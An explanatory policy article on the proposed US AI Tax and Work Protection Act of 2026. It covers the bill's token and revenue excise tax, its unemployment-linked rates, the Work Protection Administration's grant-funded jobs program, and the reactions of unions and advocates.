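# The AI Tax and Work Protection Act of 2026: responses and prospects

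## What the bill is and where it came from

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) is a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would put a new federal tax on large AI companies, raise the rate as unemployment rises, and spend the proceeds on creating jobs. A new agency in the Department of Labor, the Work Protection Administration, would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools. They would use the money to hire people for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly.

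### Dates and sponsors

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on Thursday, August 6, 2026, together with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Both the Congressional Record (2026) and the government's entry for the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), give that date. Two other sources suggest different dates. The sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), is dated August 7 and uses the word "today" in its first sentence. However, the news service MLex had already logged the sponsors' statement on the afternoon of August 6, Washington time, in *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026). Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), published in Fortune on September 1, says the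 three members introduced the bill "earlier this month," which can only be a mistake for August.

The bill is separate from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

Casar is a labor organizer whose district runs from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organization of the House Democrats' left wing. He was elected chair in December 2024, after Pramila Jayapal of Washington had reached her term limit, and took over at the start of the 119th Congress in January 2025, according to his office's *Greg Casar Elected as Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair* (2024). He is the first chair from a Republican-controlled state, according to the Washington Examiner's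 *Progressive Caucus elects new leaders to battle GOP trifecta*. The position gives him an audience but no power to move a bill through a committee. In August, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) described him as on a "media blitz" for a set of AI proposals that includes this tax.

Foushee had published a report on AI and American jobs in 2025. In June 2026, she and Casar introduced a bill for a government study of the same subject. Jacobs, whose district is in San Diego, had worked on a bill to require large employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, became a cosponsor on August 20, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* from the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

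House rules also require the sponsor to name the constitutional power behind a bill. Casar cited the clause on regulating commerce but not the one on taxation, which is odd because the bill's official title begins "To impose a tax."

### The terms

A token is the small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare one may take several. Developers charge business customers by the token, so a law firm that has a model summarize a contract pays for the tokens in both the contract and the summary. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, described the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor." Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reported that the bill defines tokens broadly, as discrete units of data.

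A token tax is a tax on the number or value of those units. Before Casar took up the idea, a March research paper, *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), proposed a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the seller would collect at the point of sale.

The tax is legally an excise tax, meaning a tax on a particular good, service or activity. The federal gasoline tax, for example, is 18.4 cents per gallon whether or not the oil company makes a profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), but they would still owe an excise tax. Asad Ramzanali, who supports the bill, directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research center.

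Companies that develop a foundation model or sell access to one would owe the tax, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which many products are built, unlike a program that only filters spam. For example, other companies build coding assistants and customer-service bots on the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

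Some foundation models, such as Meta's Llama models, are open-weight. Anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run the model without paying the developer for each use. A bank that runs one on its own machines buys no tokens, so a tax on sales would not apply to it. The sponsors would therefore charge the bank itself if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs.

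According to PolicyRisk, the bill would use the U-4 unemployment measure to set the tax rate. The headline unemployment rate counts people without work who have looked for a job in the past four weeks. U-4 also includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think none is available. The two measures usually differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, but the gap could widen if whole occupations disappeared.

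### From the May article to the August bill

Casar set out the plan ten weeks before he introduced the bill, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), a May 28 article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. He asked Congress for a tax on AI companies and an accompanying public jobs program.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) both described the bill's tax as a tax on tokens. According to the Roll Call article, Casar wanted the tax to measure both the number of tokens and the computing power "used to train and use AI models," so that companies could not escape it by manipulating their token counts.

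The worry is reasonable, because tokens have no fixed size. Each developer decides how its model splits up text, and could switch to larger tokens so that the same document yielded fewer of them. Ten days before the article appeared, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, had raised a similar problem about AI taxes in general. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he asked how anyone would identify a single token. Casar has treated tokens as a stand-in for computing. In a video clip on PolitiQuote's *Greg Casar* page, he called them "basically just a measurement of how much compute they use." That is only roughly true, since a token from a very large model takes far more computing than one from a small model.

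By August the formula no longer included computing power. The bill would tax a company on the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. Casar told Sarah Kessler of the New York Times newsletter DealBook, in an interview included in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), that the revenue measure is meant to stop companies "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token." He gave the same purpose in May, so only the measure has changed. Revenue is probably the better measure, because companies already record it in their accounts and no comparable standard exists for computing power. But the bill no longer counts the computing power a company uses to train a model before it has sold anything, as the May version would have.

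The method for adjusting the rate also changed. In May, Casar wanted whatever rate would create jobs as fast as AI eliminated them. He modeled this on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for low-income households through a charge on telephone providers. Regulators reset that charge every quarter to raise what the fund needs. The bill instead sets a schedule that starts at 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI revenue and rises with unemployment. The government therefore would not have to estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed, which nobody can yet do well. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

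Casar had also asked for a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. The sponsors' August outline has no such split. The closest provision is the rule on open-weight models, which bases the tax on what a company does with the model. That rule is an addition to the May article, which did not mention open-weight models.

### The sponsors' reasons

Casar begins with forecasts from people in the AI industry. In the May article he wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "predicts Great Depression levels of unemployment in the next five years," that Bill Gates expects humans to be unnecessary "for most things" within ten years, and that the software company Intuit had just fired thousands of people, citing AI. In the August release from his office, Amodei's prediction is worded more cautiously, as something AI "could" lead to.

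Forecasts of this kind are weak evidence by themselves, and some of the forecasters have changed their views. Roll Call reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared now looked less likely. The sponsors' own count of job losses is also modest so far. Foushee's 2025 report found 54,694 jobs lost that year with AI cited as a factor, against more than 1.1 million announced job cuts, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026). That is about one in twenty, and the count relies on the reasons given for the cuts, which may overstate or understate AI's role.

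Casar had anticipated the point, writing that he hoped the milder forecasts were right but would rather prepare a jobs program that proves unnecessary than face a crisis without one. The low starting rate fits this argument for insurance. People can accept the argument without believing the worst forecasts, but it depends on the tax doing little harm in years when unemployment stays low.

The sponsors' other main complaint is about the tax code. Employers pay payroll tax on wages, at 7.65 percent for most jobs, and nothing comparable on software. An employer who replaces a $60,000 employee with AI therefore saves $4,590 a year in payroll tax, which Casar called "functionally a tax break." Wages and AI subscriptions are both deductible as business expenses, so the difference in their tax treatment is mostly the payroll tax. If the AI cost $20,000 a year and the seller passed on the whole tax,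 the bill's starting rates would add $400 to $600 to the employer's costs, a small part of the payroll tax saving. Casar said in May only that an AI tax would "start to change" the balance. The payroll tax comparison doesn't settle whether the tax code as a whole favors automation.

Ramzanali also argues that if AI replaced workers on a large scale, the government would lose income just as more people needed its help, because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor.

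Casar says that the tax may slow the AI industry down, and he considers this an advantage because a delay in layoffs gives workers more time to adapt. When Kessler asked whether the United States had to keep up with China, he replied that being a country with mass unemployment "does not sound like leading the world." His reply is about what kind of economy is worth having, and it leaves open whether the tax would cause American companies to lose their lead in the technology.

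Foushee and Jacobs focused more on who gets the gains from AI. Jacobs warned of "the biggest wealth transfer in history" and argued that workers deserve a share of the profits because companies trained their AI systems on human work. Her argument would hold even if AI destroyed no jobs, so it is a reason to tax AI but not a particular reason for the tax to rise with unemployment.

Casar wants to spend the money on jobs rather than cash payments. He told Kessler that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute and have work. He compared retraining as the only remedy to swimming lessons on the Titanic, although his article included retraining alongside direct job creation.

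Casar's precedent is the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1935. It hired jobless Americans to build roads, schools and parks, and also employed artists and writers. At its peak in late 1938, it employed about 3.3 million people. Casar conceded in The American Prospect that the program "had flaws that we can learn from," but took it as proof that the federal government can create jobs quickly and on a large scale when it decides to.

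The proposed Work Protection Administration has the same initials as the Works Progress Administration but would operate differently. The earlier agency employed people directly, with money that Congress appropriated for relief. The new one would leave hiring to the organizations that win its grants, and its budget would depend on AI companies' sales and the unemployment rate.

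## How the tax and the jobs program would work

Each year a taxable company would pay the larger of two amounts, one based on the value of its tokens and the other on its AI revenue. The money would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration. The sponsors' press release describes the tax briefly, and PolicyRisk's longer summary of the bill adds the exemptions, the grant rules and the start date.

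### Who would pay

According to PolicyRisk, a company would owe the tax if it develops a qualifying foundation model, sells access to one or modifies one. OpenAI would owe it as a developer. A cloud company that rents out another developer's model would owe it as a seller. A company that retrains an existing model to read legal contracts might owe it for the modification.

The sponsors say they want to tax "large" AI companies, but neither they nor PolicyRisk says how large a company must be to owe the tax. The cutoff matters most to small software firms that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a startup pays a model developer $60 for tokens and sells the finished product for $100. If both companies owed 3 percent of revenue, the government would collect $1.80 from the developer and $3 from the startup, for a total of $4.80. If the startup were too small to owe the tax, the government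 would collect only the $1.80. European value-added taxes avoid this double taxation by giving each business credit for the tax its suppliers have already paid. PolicyRisk mentions no such credit in the bill.

The scope of the tax also depends on the term "foundation model". The U.S. Congress entry for the bill lists the existing laws that the bill cites, including the section of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act that defines AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, which includes spam filters. If the sponsors have borrowed this definition, only the narrower term keeps the tax from applying to ordinary software.

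The bill would exclude some research and nonprofit uses from the tax. According to PolicyRisk, the exclusion applies to uses, not whole organizations, so a developer might owe tax on most of its business but not on the access it gives to university scientists. The Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor Departments, and would probably have to settle many questions about which uses qualify after the bill became law.

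### The formula

The tax is the larger of these two amounts:

- token rate × market value of the company's tokens
- revenue rate × (AI revenue + covered transactions with affiliates)

The bill combines a token tax and an AI revenue tax, which Ramzanali lists as separate options for Congress. The token tax rate is 2 percent and the revenue tax rate is 3 percent as long as the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5 percent.

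An affiliate is a company under the same ownership. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine and office software. If one Google company charged another for that use, the charge could count toward the revenue amount even though no outside customer had paid it. Without such a rule, a corporation could keep its model in one subsidiary, sell access cheaply to a sister company, and let the sister company sell the results as something other than AI. Osmonbekov reported that only "certain" affiliate transactions count. The price the company must use also matters, because a corporation can set its internal prices as low as it likes. Income tax law handles the same problem by requiring the price that unrelated companies would have charged each other.

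Three invented companies show how the formula works at the starting rates.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $10 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Covered affiliate transactions | none | none | $3 billion |
| Market value of tokens | $10 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 3% revenue amount | $300 million | $120 million | $210 million |
| 2% token amount | $200 million | $180 million | $180 million |
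| Tax owed | $300 million | $180 million | $210 million |

Company A pays on revenue because its two measures are equal and the revenue rate is higher. Company B pays on tokens, and its tax comes to 4.5 percent of the revenue it received. Company C has the same sales and tokens as Company B, but its dealings with affiliates raise the revenue amount above the token amount.

The token amount is larger when token value is more than 1.5 times revenue, including covered affiliate transactions, because the rate is 2% on token value and 3% on revenue. Company B's token value is 2.25 times its revenue.

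Company A would need a taxable profit of about $1.43 billion to owe the same $300 million in federal corporate income tax at the 21 percent rate. The excise tax is therefore larger than the income tax for any company whose taxable profit is less than about 14 percent of its revenue.

### Which tokens count

Casar has described the revenue measure as a safeguard in case companies manipulate their tokens. At the starting rates, however, most companies would pay on revenue, and the token measure would act more as the safeguard, applying to companies that process far more tokens than they charge for.

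The token measure is also harder to manipulate than his explanation suggests, because it uses the value of tokens rather than their number. Suppose a developer doubled the size of its tokens, so that a contract that used to take 10,000 tokens took 5,000. The developer would have to double the price of each token to earn the same money, so the tokens' total value and the tax on it would stay the same, whereas a tax on the number of tokens would fall by half.

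Public descriptions of the bill differ on whether free and internal use counts toward the token measure, which affects how often the measure applies. In their release, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar and the other sponsors refer to the tokens that companies "sell." PolicyRisk refers to tokens "processed," which would include chatbot answers to people who pay nothing. The bill's official title mentions "token usage," and Foushee spoke in the release of "tokens used by large AI companies."

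The broader reading is more likely because PolicyRisk was summarizing the bill's provisions, while the sponsors were writing for the press. The official title also fits PolicyRisk's wording better. The formula supports the broader reading too. If only sold tokens counted, their market value would usually be close to what customers paid for them and would rarely reach 1.5 times revenue. The main exception would be flat-rate subscriptions. If a customer pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost a business $50, the tax is $1.00 on the token measure and $0.60 on the revenue measure. But each company would compare its totals for the year, so light users would offset heavy ones.

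If free use counts, the token measure can produce a higher tax than the revenue measure. For example, a company might earn $1 billion from AI subscriptions and also run a free chatbot. If all the tokens it processes would cost $4 billion at its prices for business customers, it would owe $80 million on tokens, compared with $30 million on revenue.

Counting the tokens should not be difficult. As Casar pointed out in The American Prospect, AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. Pricing tokens that nobody bought would be harder. A developer may charge many times more for its best model than for its smallest, offer discounts to big customers, and cut its prices several times a year. The Treasury would have to decide whether to value a free answer at the list price or at the lower price that large customers pay.

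Internal use raises the same difficulty. A developer's engineers use its models to write code and run experiments, and there is no invoice to show what the tokens were worth. Training also processes tokens, but it would add almost nothing to the tax. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that text would have a market value of $15 million, and the tax would be $300,000.

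### Open-weight models

A bank that owed the tax because it ran an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs would have no AI sales, so its revenue amount would be zero and its tax would presumably depend on the token measure. The market value could come from the prices other companies charge per token for access to the same models. If the bank's use for the year would have cost $50 million at those prices, the bank would owe $1 million at the starting rate.

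It may be hard to prove that a company used a model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that installs a model and fires 200 call-center workers the next month is an easy case. Another bank might cut 200 jobs over three years by not replacing workers who leave. The phrase "reduce workforce costs" seems broad enough to cover that bank too. A fast-growing bank might use a model to avoid hiring 200 more people, in which case its payroll would never fall. To tax that bank, the government would have to estimate how many people it would have employed without AI.

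Companies that buy access to a closed model, available only through its developer or a licensed seller, would face no such test. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans faster and keeps all its staff. It would owe nothing if it ran an open-weight model, but if it bought tokens from OpenAI, OpenAI would owe tax on the sale and might raise the hospital's price by 2 or 3 percent. This would give companies that aren't cutting staff a small reason to prefer open-weight models, although at the starting rates other differences in price and quality would usually matter more.

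Jacobs said in the release that the bill would "tax certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts." Her description fits the open-weight rule much better than the rest of the tax. OpenAI would owe the same amount on a sale whether the customer used the model to replace staff or help them. Job losses would affect OpenAI's tax only through the national unemployment figures.

### The unemployment trigger

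The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's statistical agency, publishes U-4 every month. It calculates the rate as follows:

U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)

U-4 counts discouraged workers, whom the headline unemployment rate leaves out. In round numbers, a labor force of 170 million with 7.5 million unemployed has a headline rate of 4.4 percent. Adding half a million discouraged workers gives a U-4 of 4.7 percent. About 525,000 more people would have to lose their jobs and stay out of work for U-4 to reach 5 percent.

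In an ordinary economy, unemployment would therefore be only a little below the trigger while the starting rates applied. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, so it crosses 5 percent when the headline rate is about 4.6 or 4.7 percent. In 2025 the headline rate moved between 4.0 and 4.6 percent.

PolicyRisk reports only that both rates rise "under the bill's formulas" when unemployment is above 5 percent, and Osmonbekov gives only the starting rates. The higher rates will largely determine how much the bill could do in a crisis. At 8 percent unemployment, a revenue rate of 4 percent would leave the program small, while a rate of 15 percent would make it a major part of federal policy.

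Whether the rates rise smoothly or in steps also matters, because the monthly unemployment rate comes from a household survey with a margin of error of about two-tenths of a point. If the tax rate on revenue jumped by a full percentage point at some threshold, a change in measured unemployment within that margin could add $100 million to the tax of a company with $10 billion in revenue. A smooth formula, or an average over several months, would mostly remove the problem.

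Because U-4 is a national figure, it would hardly change if AI destroyed jobs in one occupation. If 300,000 customer-service workers lost their jobs and none found another, U-4 would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. It would rise even less if some of them retired or went back to school, because U-4 excludes people who stop looking for work for those reasons.

U-4 also leaves out harm to people who still have jobs. A translator whose work falls from 40 hours a week to 15 counts as employed, and so does a programmer who takes a warehouse job at half the pay. A broader measure, U-6, includes people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work, but the bill does not use it to set the rate.

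A separate part of the bill would at least track these effects. PolicyRisk reports that it would authorize $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics from fiscal year 2027 through 2031, or $100 million in total, to study how AI affects work. Congress would usually still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The bureau would have to report on lower pay, shorter hours and the spread of temporary jobs as well as job losses. PolicyRisk does not describe any link between those reports and the tax rate, so a finding that AI had cut millions of people's pay would not by itself raise the tax.

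### Start date and suspension

According to PolicyRisk, "covered transactions" take effect one year after enactment. This probably means the whole tax would start then, although PolicyRisk also uses the phrase more narrowly for dealings between related companies. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, companies would start owing the tax on March 1, 2028. Since the tax is annual, the first full payment might come later.

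PolicyRisk reports that the trust fund could pay for training from fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. But even if the bill became law in December 2026, the delay means the tax would not begin until December 2027. The fund would have no AI tax money in that first fiscal year, so it could pay for training only if Congress supplied money from elsewhere.

The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in what PolicyRisk calls "extraordinary national emergencies." Unemployment may well be high in such an emergency. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020, and the unemployment rate rose to nearly 15 percent the following month. Under this bill, the formula would have set a much higher tax just as the Treasury gained the power to suspend it. A suspension could help companies short of cash, but it would also cut off the jobs program when the most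 people needed it.

### The trust fund

All the tax revenue would go into the trust fund, which would pay for the Work Protection Administration and its grants. A federal trust fund is an account that the government reserves for a particular purpose. The federal gasoline tax, for example, goes mainly into the Highway Trust Fund.

Reserving money for a purpose does not guarantee that the government will spend it. For many years, Congress spent less from the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund than cargo charges brought in, leaving billions of dollars unspent. PolicyRisk reports that the bill "allows specified appropriations" from the new fund, but this wording leaves unclear whether the agency could spend the money as it arrived or would need approval from Congress each year. If it needed approval, a rise in unemployment would automatically raise the tax, but funding more jobs would still depend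 on Congress.

The agency could spend up to 20 percent of the fund's money each year on training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the 2014 law behind the federal network of job centers. It could also spend less on training and more on jobs.

### The grants

States, nonprofits and the other eligible groups would compete for the job-creation grants. Many other federal programs instead use a formula to divide money among the states by population or unemployment. Competition would let the agency choose the best plans, but it would also favor places with staff experienced in writing applications, which may not be the places with the most layoffs.

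The grants could pay for work in 17 fields. PolicyRisk's examples include child care, education, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news, and Leddy adds elder care and scientific research. Many of these jobs are hard to automate because they involve physical work or personal care. They are also quite different from the office jobs people most often expect AI to replace. A laid-off paralegal would need training to work as an electrician on a housing project, so the training money and the choice of fields depend on each other.

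PolicyRisk lists several conditions for the jobs:

- The worker must be an adult, and the job must be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week.
- Pay must be at or above the minimum wage that applies.
- Health coverage must be comparable to that of federal employees.
- The worker must get at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.
- A human being must perform the main duties of the job.

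The wage rule is weak compared with the rules on benefits. Thirty hours a week at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour comes to $11,310 a year, although many states and cities have higher minimums. The leave rule goes well beyond current federal law, which guarantees many workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave. A grant-funded job could therefore pay very little but offer better benefits than most similar private jobs.

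The rule about human duties would stop a school district from using a grant to buy tutoring software. The district could hire a tutor, who could probably use AI to prepare lessons as long as the tutor did most of the teaching.

The bill also cites the section of federal labor law that protects employees' right to organize and bargain collectively, according to the U.S. Congress entry. PolicyRisk does not mention a rule on organizing or bargaining. The bill might extend this right to all grant-funded workers. That would be a substantial change for some of them, because the federal law does not cover state and city employees, and some states restrict public employees' bargaining.

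PolicyRisk mentions no requirement to hire people who lost their jobs to AI, or even people who are unemployed. This makes the program simpler, since nobody has to prove why a former employer let a worker go. But a nurse could leave a private hospital for a grant-funded clinic, and unemployment would fall only if the hospital replaced her with someone who was out of work. A city could also use a grant to pay for a job that it would have funded anyway. The federal government had this problem in the 1970s with grants for public jobs under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act.

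The agency would give priority to permanent jobs, but its income would vary. Suppose a county wins a grant when unemployment is high and hires 50 child care workers. As the economy recovers, the tax rate falls and the trust fund may take in less. The county would then have to find the money itself or lay the workers off. The Works Progress Administration had less of this problem because it offered relief work rather than lasting careers. The new agency could keep a reserve from good years or limit the number of permanent jobs it funded, but either would mean fewer jobs during a crisis.

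The agency's director would have to report on the grants and the jobs within a year of the first award, and then annually.

### How many jobs the tax could pay for

The sponsors' release does not estimate how much the tax would raise, and PolicyRisk does not report an official estimate. Congress relies on the Joint Committee on Taxation for revenue estimates of tax bills. The Congressional Budget Office normally publishes a full cost estimate after a committee approves a bill, and PolicyRisk lists this one only as introduced.

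As a rough illustration, if companies had $100 billion in taxable AI sales and all paid the tax on revenue at 3 percent, it would raise $3 billion. That would pay for 30,000 jobs at $100,000 each a year. If the agency spent the full 20 percent on training, the remaining $2.4 billion would pay for 24,000 jobs, before the agency's own running costs.

One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, so 30,000 jobs would lower the unemployment rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, even if unemployed people filled all of them.

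The assumption of $100,000 per job is reasonable for a mid-level position. A $60,000 salary plus the employer's payroll tax comes to $64,590, and family health coverage could add about $20,000. That would leave about $15,000 for a substitute during paid leave, equipment and management. A child care job might cost less. A construction job would usually cost much more, because the grant might also have to pay for materials. At $60,000 per job, $3 billion would pay for 50,000 jobs, and at $150,000 it would pay for 20,000.

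The amount of taxable sales is harder to estimate because it depends on what the Treasury counts as AI revenue. When Microsoft sells office software with a built-in AI assistant, part of the price is for the AI, but the customer's invoice may not show how much. Google may earn advertising money from a search page with an AI answer at the top. The table below uses three possible levels of sales. The 3 percent rate is the bill's starting rate, and the 6 and 12 percent rates are assumptions about possible higher rates. Each job costs $100,000.

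| Taxable AI sales | Jobs at 3% | Jobs at 6% | Jobs at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| $300 billion | 90,000 | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| $1 trillion | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million |

Paying for 1.7 million jobs, enough to offset a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment, would cost $170 billion a year. At 3 percent, the tax would raise that much only if AI sales reached about $5.7 trillion. With $1 trillion in sales, the rate would have to be 17 percent. The bill could cushion a small loss of jobs if the AI industry were much larger, but it could not offset unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression unless its higher rates were very steep.

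The $3 billion in this example is also small next to the federal tax breaks that the largest technology companies receive. Ramzanali, using figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in such breaks in 2025; the tax would equal 4 percent of that.

Casar expects the tax to raise more money as the need for it grows. In the DealBook interview included in MATR, he argued that the tax would pay for more jobs as companies used more AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, wrote in the sponsors' release that the tax "will raise little revenue" if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong.

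Both statements assume that AI sales and job losses rise and fall together, but they may not. AI could become a trillion-dollar business by helping people work faster, without putting many of them out of work. At the starting rate, the tax would then raise $30 billion a year when few people needed the jobs. Tax revenue could also fall while job losses rise. If AI companies cut the price of a token by 90 percent and their customers used five times as many, those customers would be doing five times as much work with AI, and perhaps replacing more people, but the value of the tokens would fall by half. The tax on them would also fall by half unless the government raised the rate.

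## Who supports the bill

Two large unions, the AFT (which began as a teachers' union) and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), backed the bill when it came out. Several policy experts also backed it, along with the progressive advocacy groups Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, AFT president Randi Weingarten and Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, joined the sponsors on the press call that announced the bill.

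Casar's office gave these groups as examples, so the bill may have other backers. But most of the country's largest unions are not on the list, and only three other House members had signed on to the bill by late August.

### What the endorsers said

The sponsors' release has no statement from either union or from Sperling. It quotes two advocates and two university researchers.

Alex Jacquez, who leads policy at Groundwork Collaborative, Groundwork Action's sister organization, praised Casar for trying to "define who should pay the cost" of AI's effects on jobs. Sean Vitka, executive director of Demand Progress Action, said serious proposals on AI are "far too hard to find in Congress." Neither discussed the tax rates or the grants, so their statements support the general idea more than the bill's specific design.

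Demand Progress and Casar also agree about campaign money. In June the group launched AI Money Watch, which tracks the AI industry's election spending, according to Common Dreams. Casar urged Democrats to refuse the industry's support the same week he introduced the bill.

Asad Ramzanali, whose paper on AI taxes lists many other options, argued for the jobs program. "The most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment," he said. He wants the government to "design, debate, and prototype" a modern Works Progress Administration now, before large numbers of people need one.

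Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defended the tax as safe whether or not Silicon Valley is right that AI will replace millions of workers. If it is right, the country will need a plan, and the tax will help pay for it. If it is wrong, the tax will raise little, so Congress will have done little harm by passing it.

### Testing Booth's argument

If AI turns out to be less useful than its makers expect, sales would fall short of the forecasts and Booth would be right. On $50 billion in taxable sales, the 3 percent tax would raise $1.5 billion a year.

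But AI could also sell very well while people keep their jobs, and Osmonbekov reported that the bill's starting rates apply even in a year of low unemployment. With $500 billion in taxable sales, AI companies would owe $15 billion. That is only about 0.2 percent of federal spending, so the government may still consider it "little." It would matter much more to the companies, since one with a 10 percent profit margin would pay almost a third of its profit.

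Booth's argument would fit better if the rates were zero until unemployment passed 5 percent, but there is a good reason to charge something earlier. An agency with no income in normal times would have to hire staff, write its rules and choose its first projects in the middle of a crisis. A small permanent tax would pay for the trial run that Ramzanali wants. The agency might also be able to save some of the money. Saving $3 billion a year for ten years would pay for 300,000 one-year jobs at $100,000 each, before interest.

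The other half of the argument, that the tax would pay for jobs if the forecasts are right, is weaker. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 percent. In a labor force of 170 million, that would mean about 26.5 million more unemployed people than at a 4.4 percent rate. Jobs for all of them at $100,000 each would cost $2.65 trillion a year. Even at a 30 percent tax rate, AI companies would need almost $9 trillion in annual sales to cover it.

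The bill doesn't have to employ everyone to be worthwhile, and unemployment insurance and other programs would carry part of the load.

### What the two unions could gain

AFSCME's members work for state and local governments, in jobs ranging from hospital care to trash collection. The AFT represents many nurses and public employees as well as teachers. Many of the grant-funded jobs in education, health and child care would be with employers that already bargain with these two unions, and the unions could also apply for grants.

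AFSCME has a further reason to want federal money for public services. In August, its executive board and a local from Washington State submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), to the union's convention. According to the resolution, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, is causing state and local budget shortfalls, and many officials are using AI as an excuse to eliminate jobs. Grants would ease the shortfalls, and officials could not spend the money on software instead of staff.

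The resolution would commit AFSCME to "advocate for taxes on the AI industry," which is unusual among the unions' statements on AI. It would use the money mainly for retraining and support, similar to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The bill, by contrast, limits spending on training and puts jobs first.

The bill also poses some risk to the unions. The grants could pay as little as the minimum wage, and PolicyRisk mentions no rule against replacing existing staff with grant-funded workers. A city short of money might let a union position lapse and use a grant to fill a similar one more cheaply. If the bill gives the new workers bargaining rights, that would reduce the risk.

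The AFT supports the bill, but it also has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI, as Mills Rodrigo reported. All three companies would probably owe the tax. Weingarten evidently sees no contradiction between working with the companies and taxing them. She has taken a similar middle position on data centers. She appeared at the event where Bernie Sanders presented his bill for a national moratorium on building them, but said her union does not support one.

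Self-interest can't fully explain which unions endorsed the bill, because two unions that could benefit from it are not on the list of endorsers. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) represents many home care, child care and hospital workers, so it could gain about as much as AFSCME. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) includes the main union for newspaper journalists, and local news is one of the fields the grants could support.

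### Unions without a known position

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, appears to have taken no public position on the bill. The same is true of the SEIU, the CWA, the Teamsters and North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions. This doesn't mean they oppose it. The AFT and AFSCME both belong to the AFL-CIO, which may have left the matter to its members.

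The building trades unions have the clearest reason to be cautious about the bill. According to Mills Rodrigo, they announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and, in April, an agreement to build a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that electricians' and plumbers' unions have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against moratoriums on data centers.

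The bill would tax AI sales but not data center construction, and it would pay for work on housing and infrastructure, which construction unions normally welcome. But companies spent over $133 billion on building data centers in the past two years, or about $67 billion a year, while $100 billion in AI sales would bring in only $3 billion at the starting rate for all 17 fields combined. A construction union that thought the tax might slow the data center boom even slightly would have little reason to support it.

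Wages could be another obstacle. Construction unions usually insist that public projects pay the "prevailing wage," the local going rate for each trade, which is often close to union pay. The federal prevailing wage law, the Davis-Bacon Act, generally covers grant-funded projects only when Congress extends it to them. The U.S. Congress list of laws that the bill cites includes the federal minimum wage but not Davis-Bacon. If the bill has no prevailing wage rule, a contractor could build grant-funded housing with workers who earn far less than union electricians.

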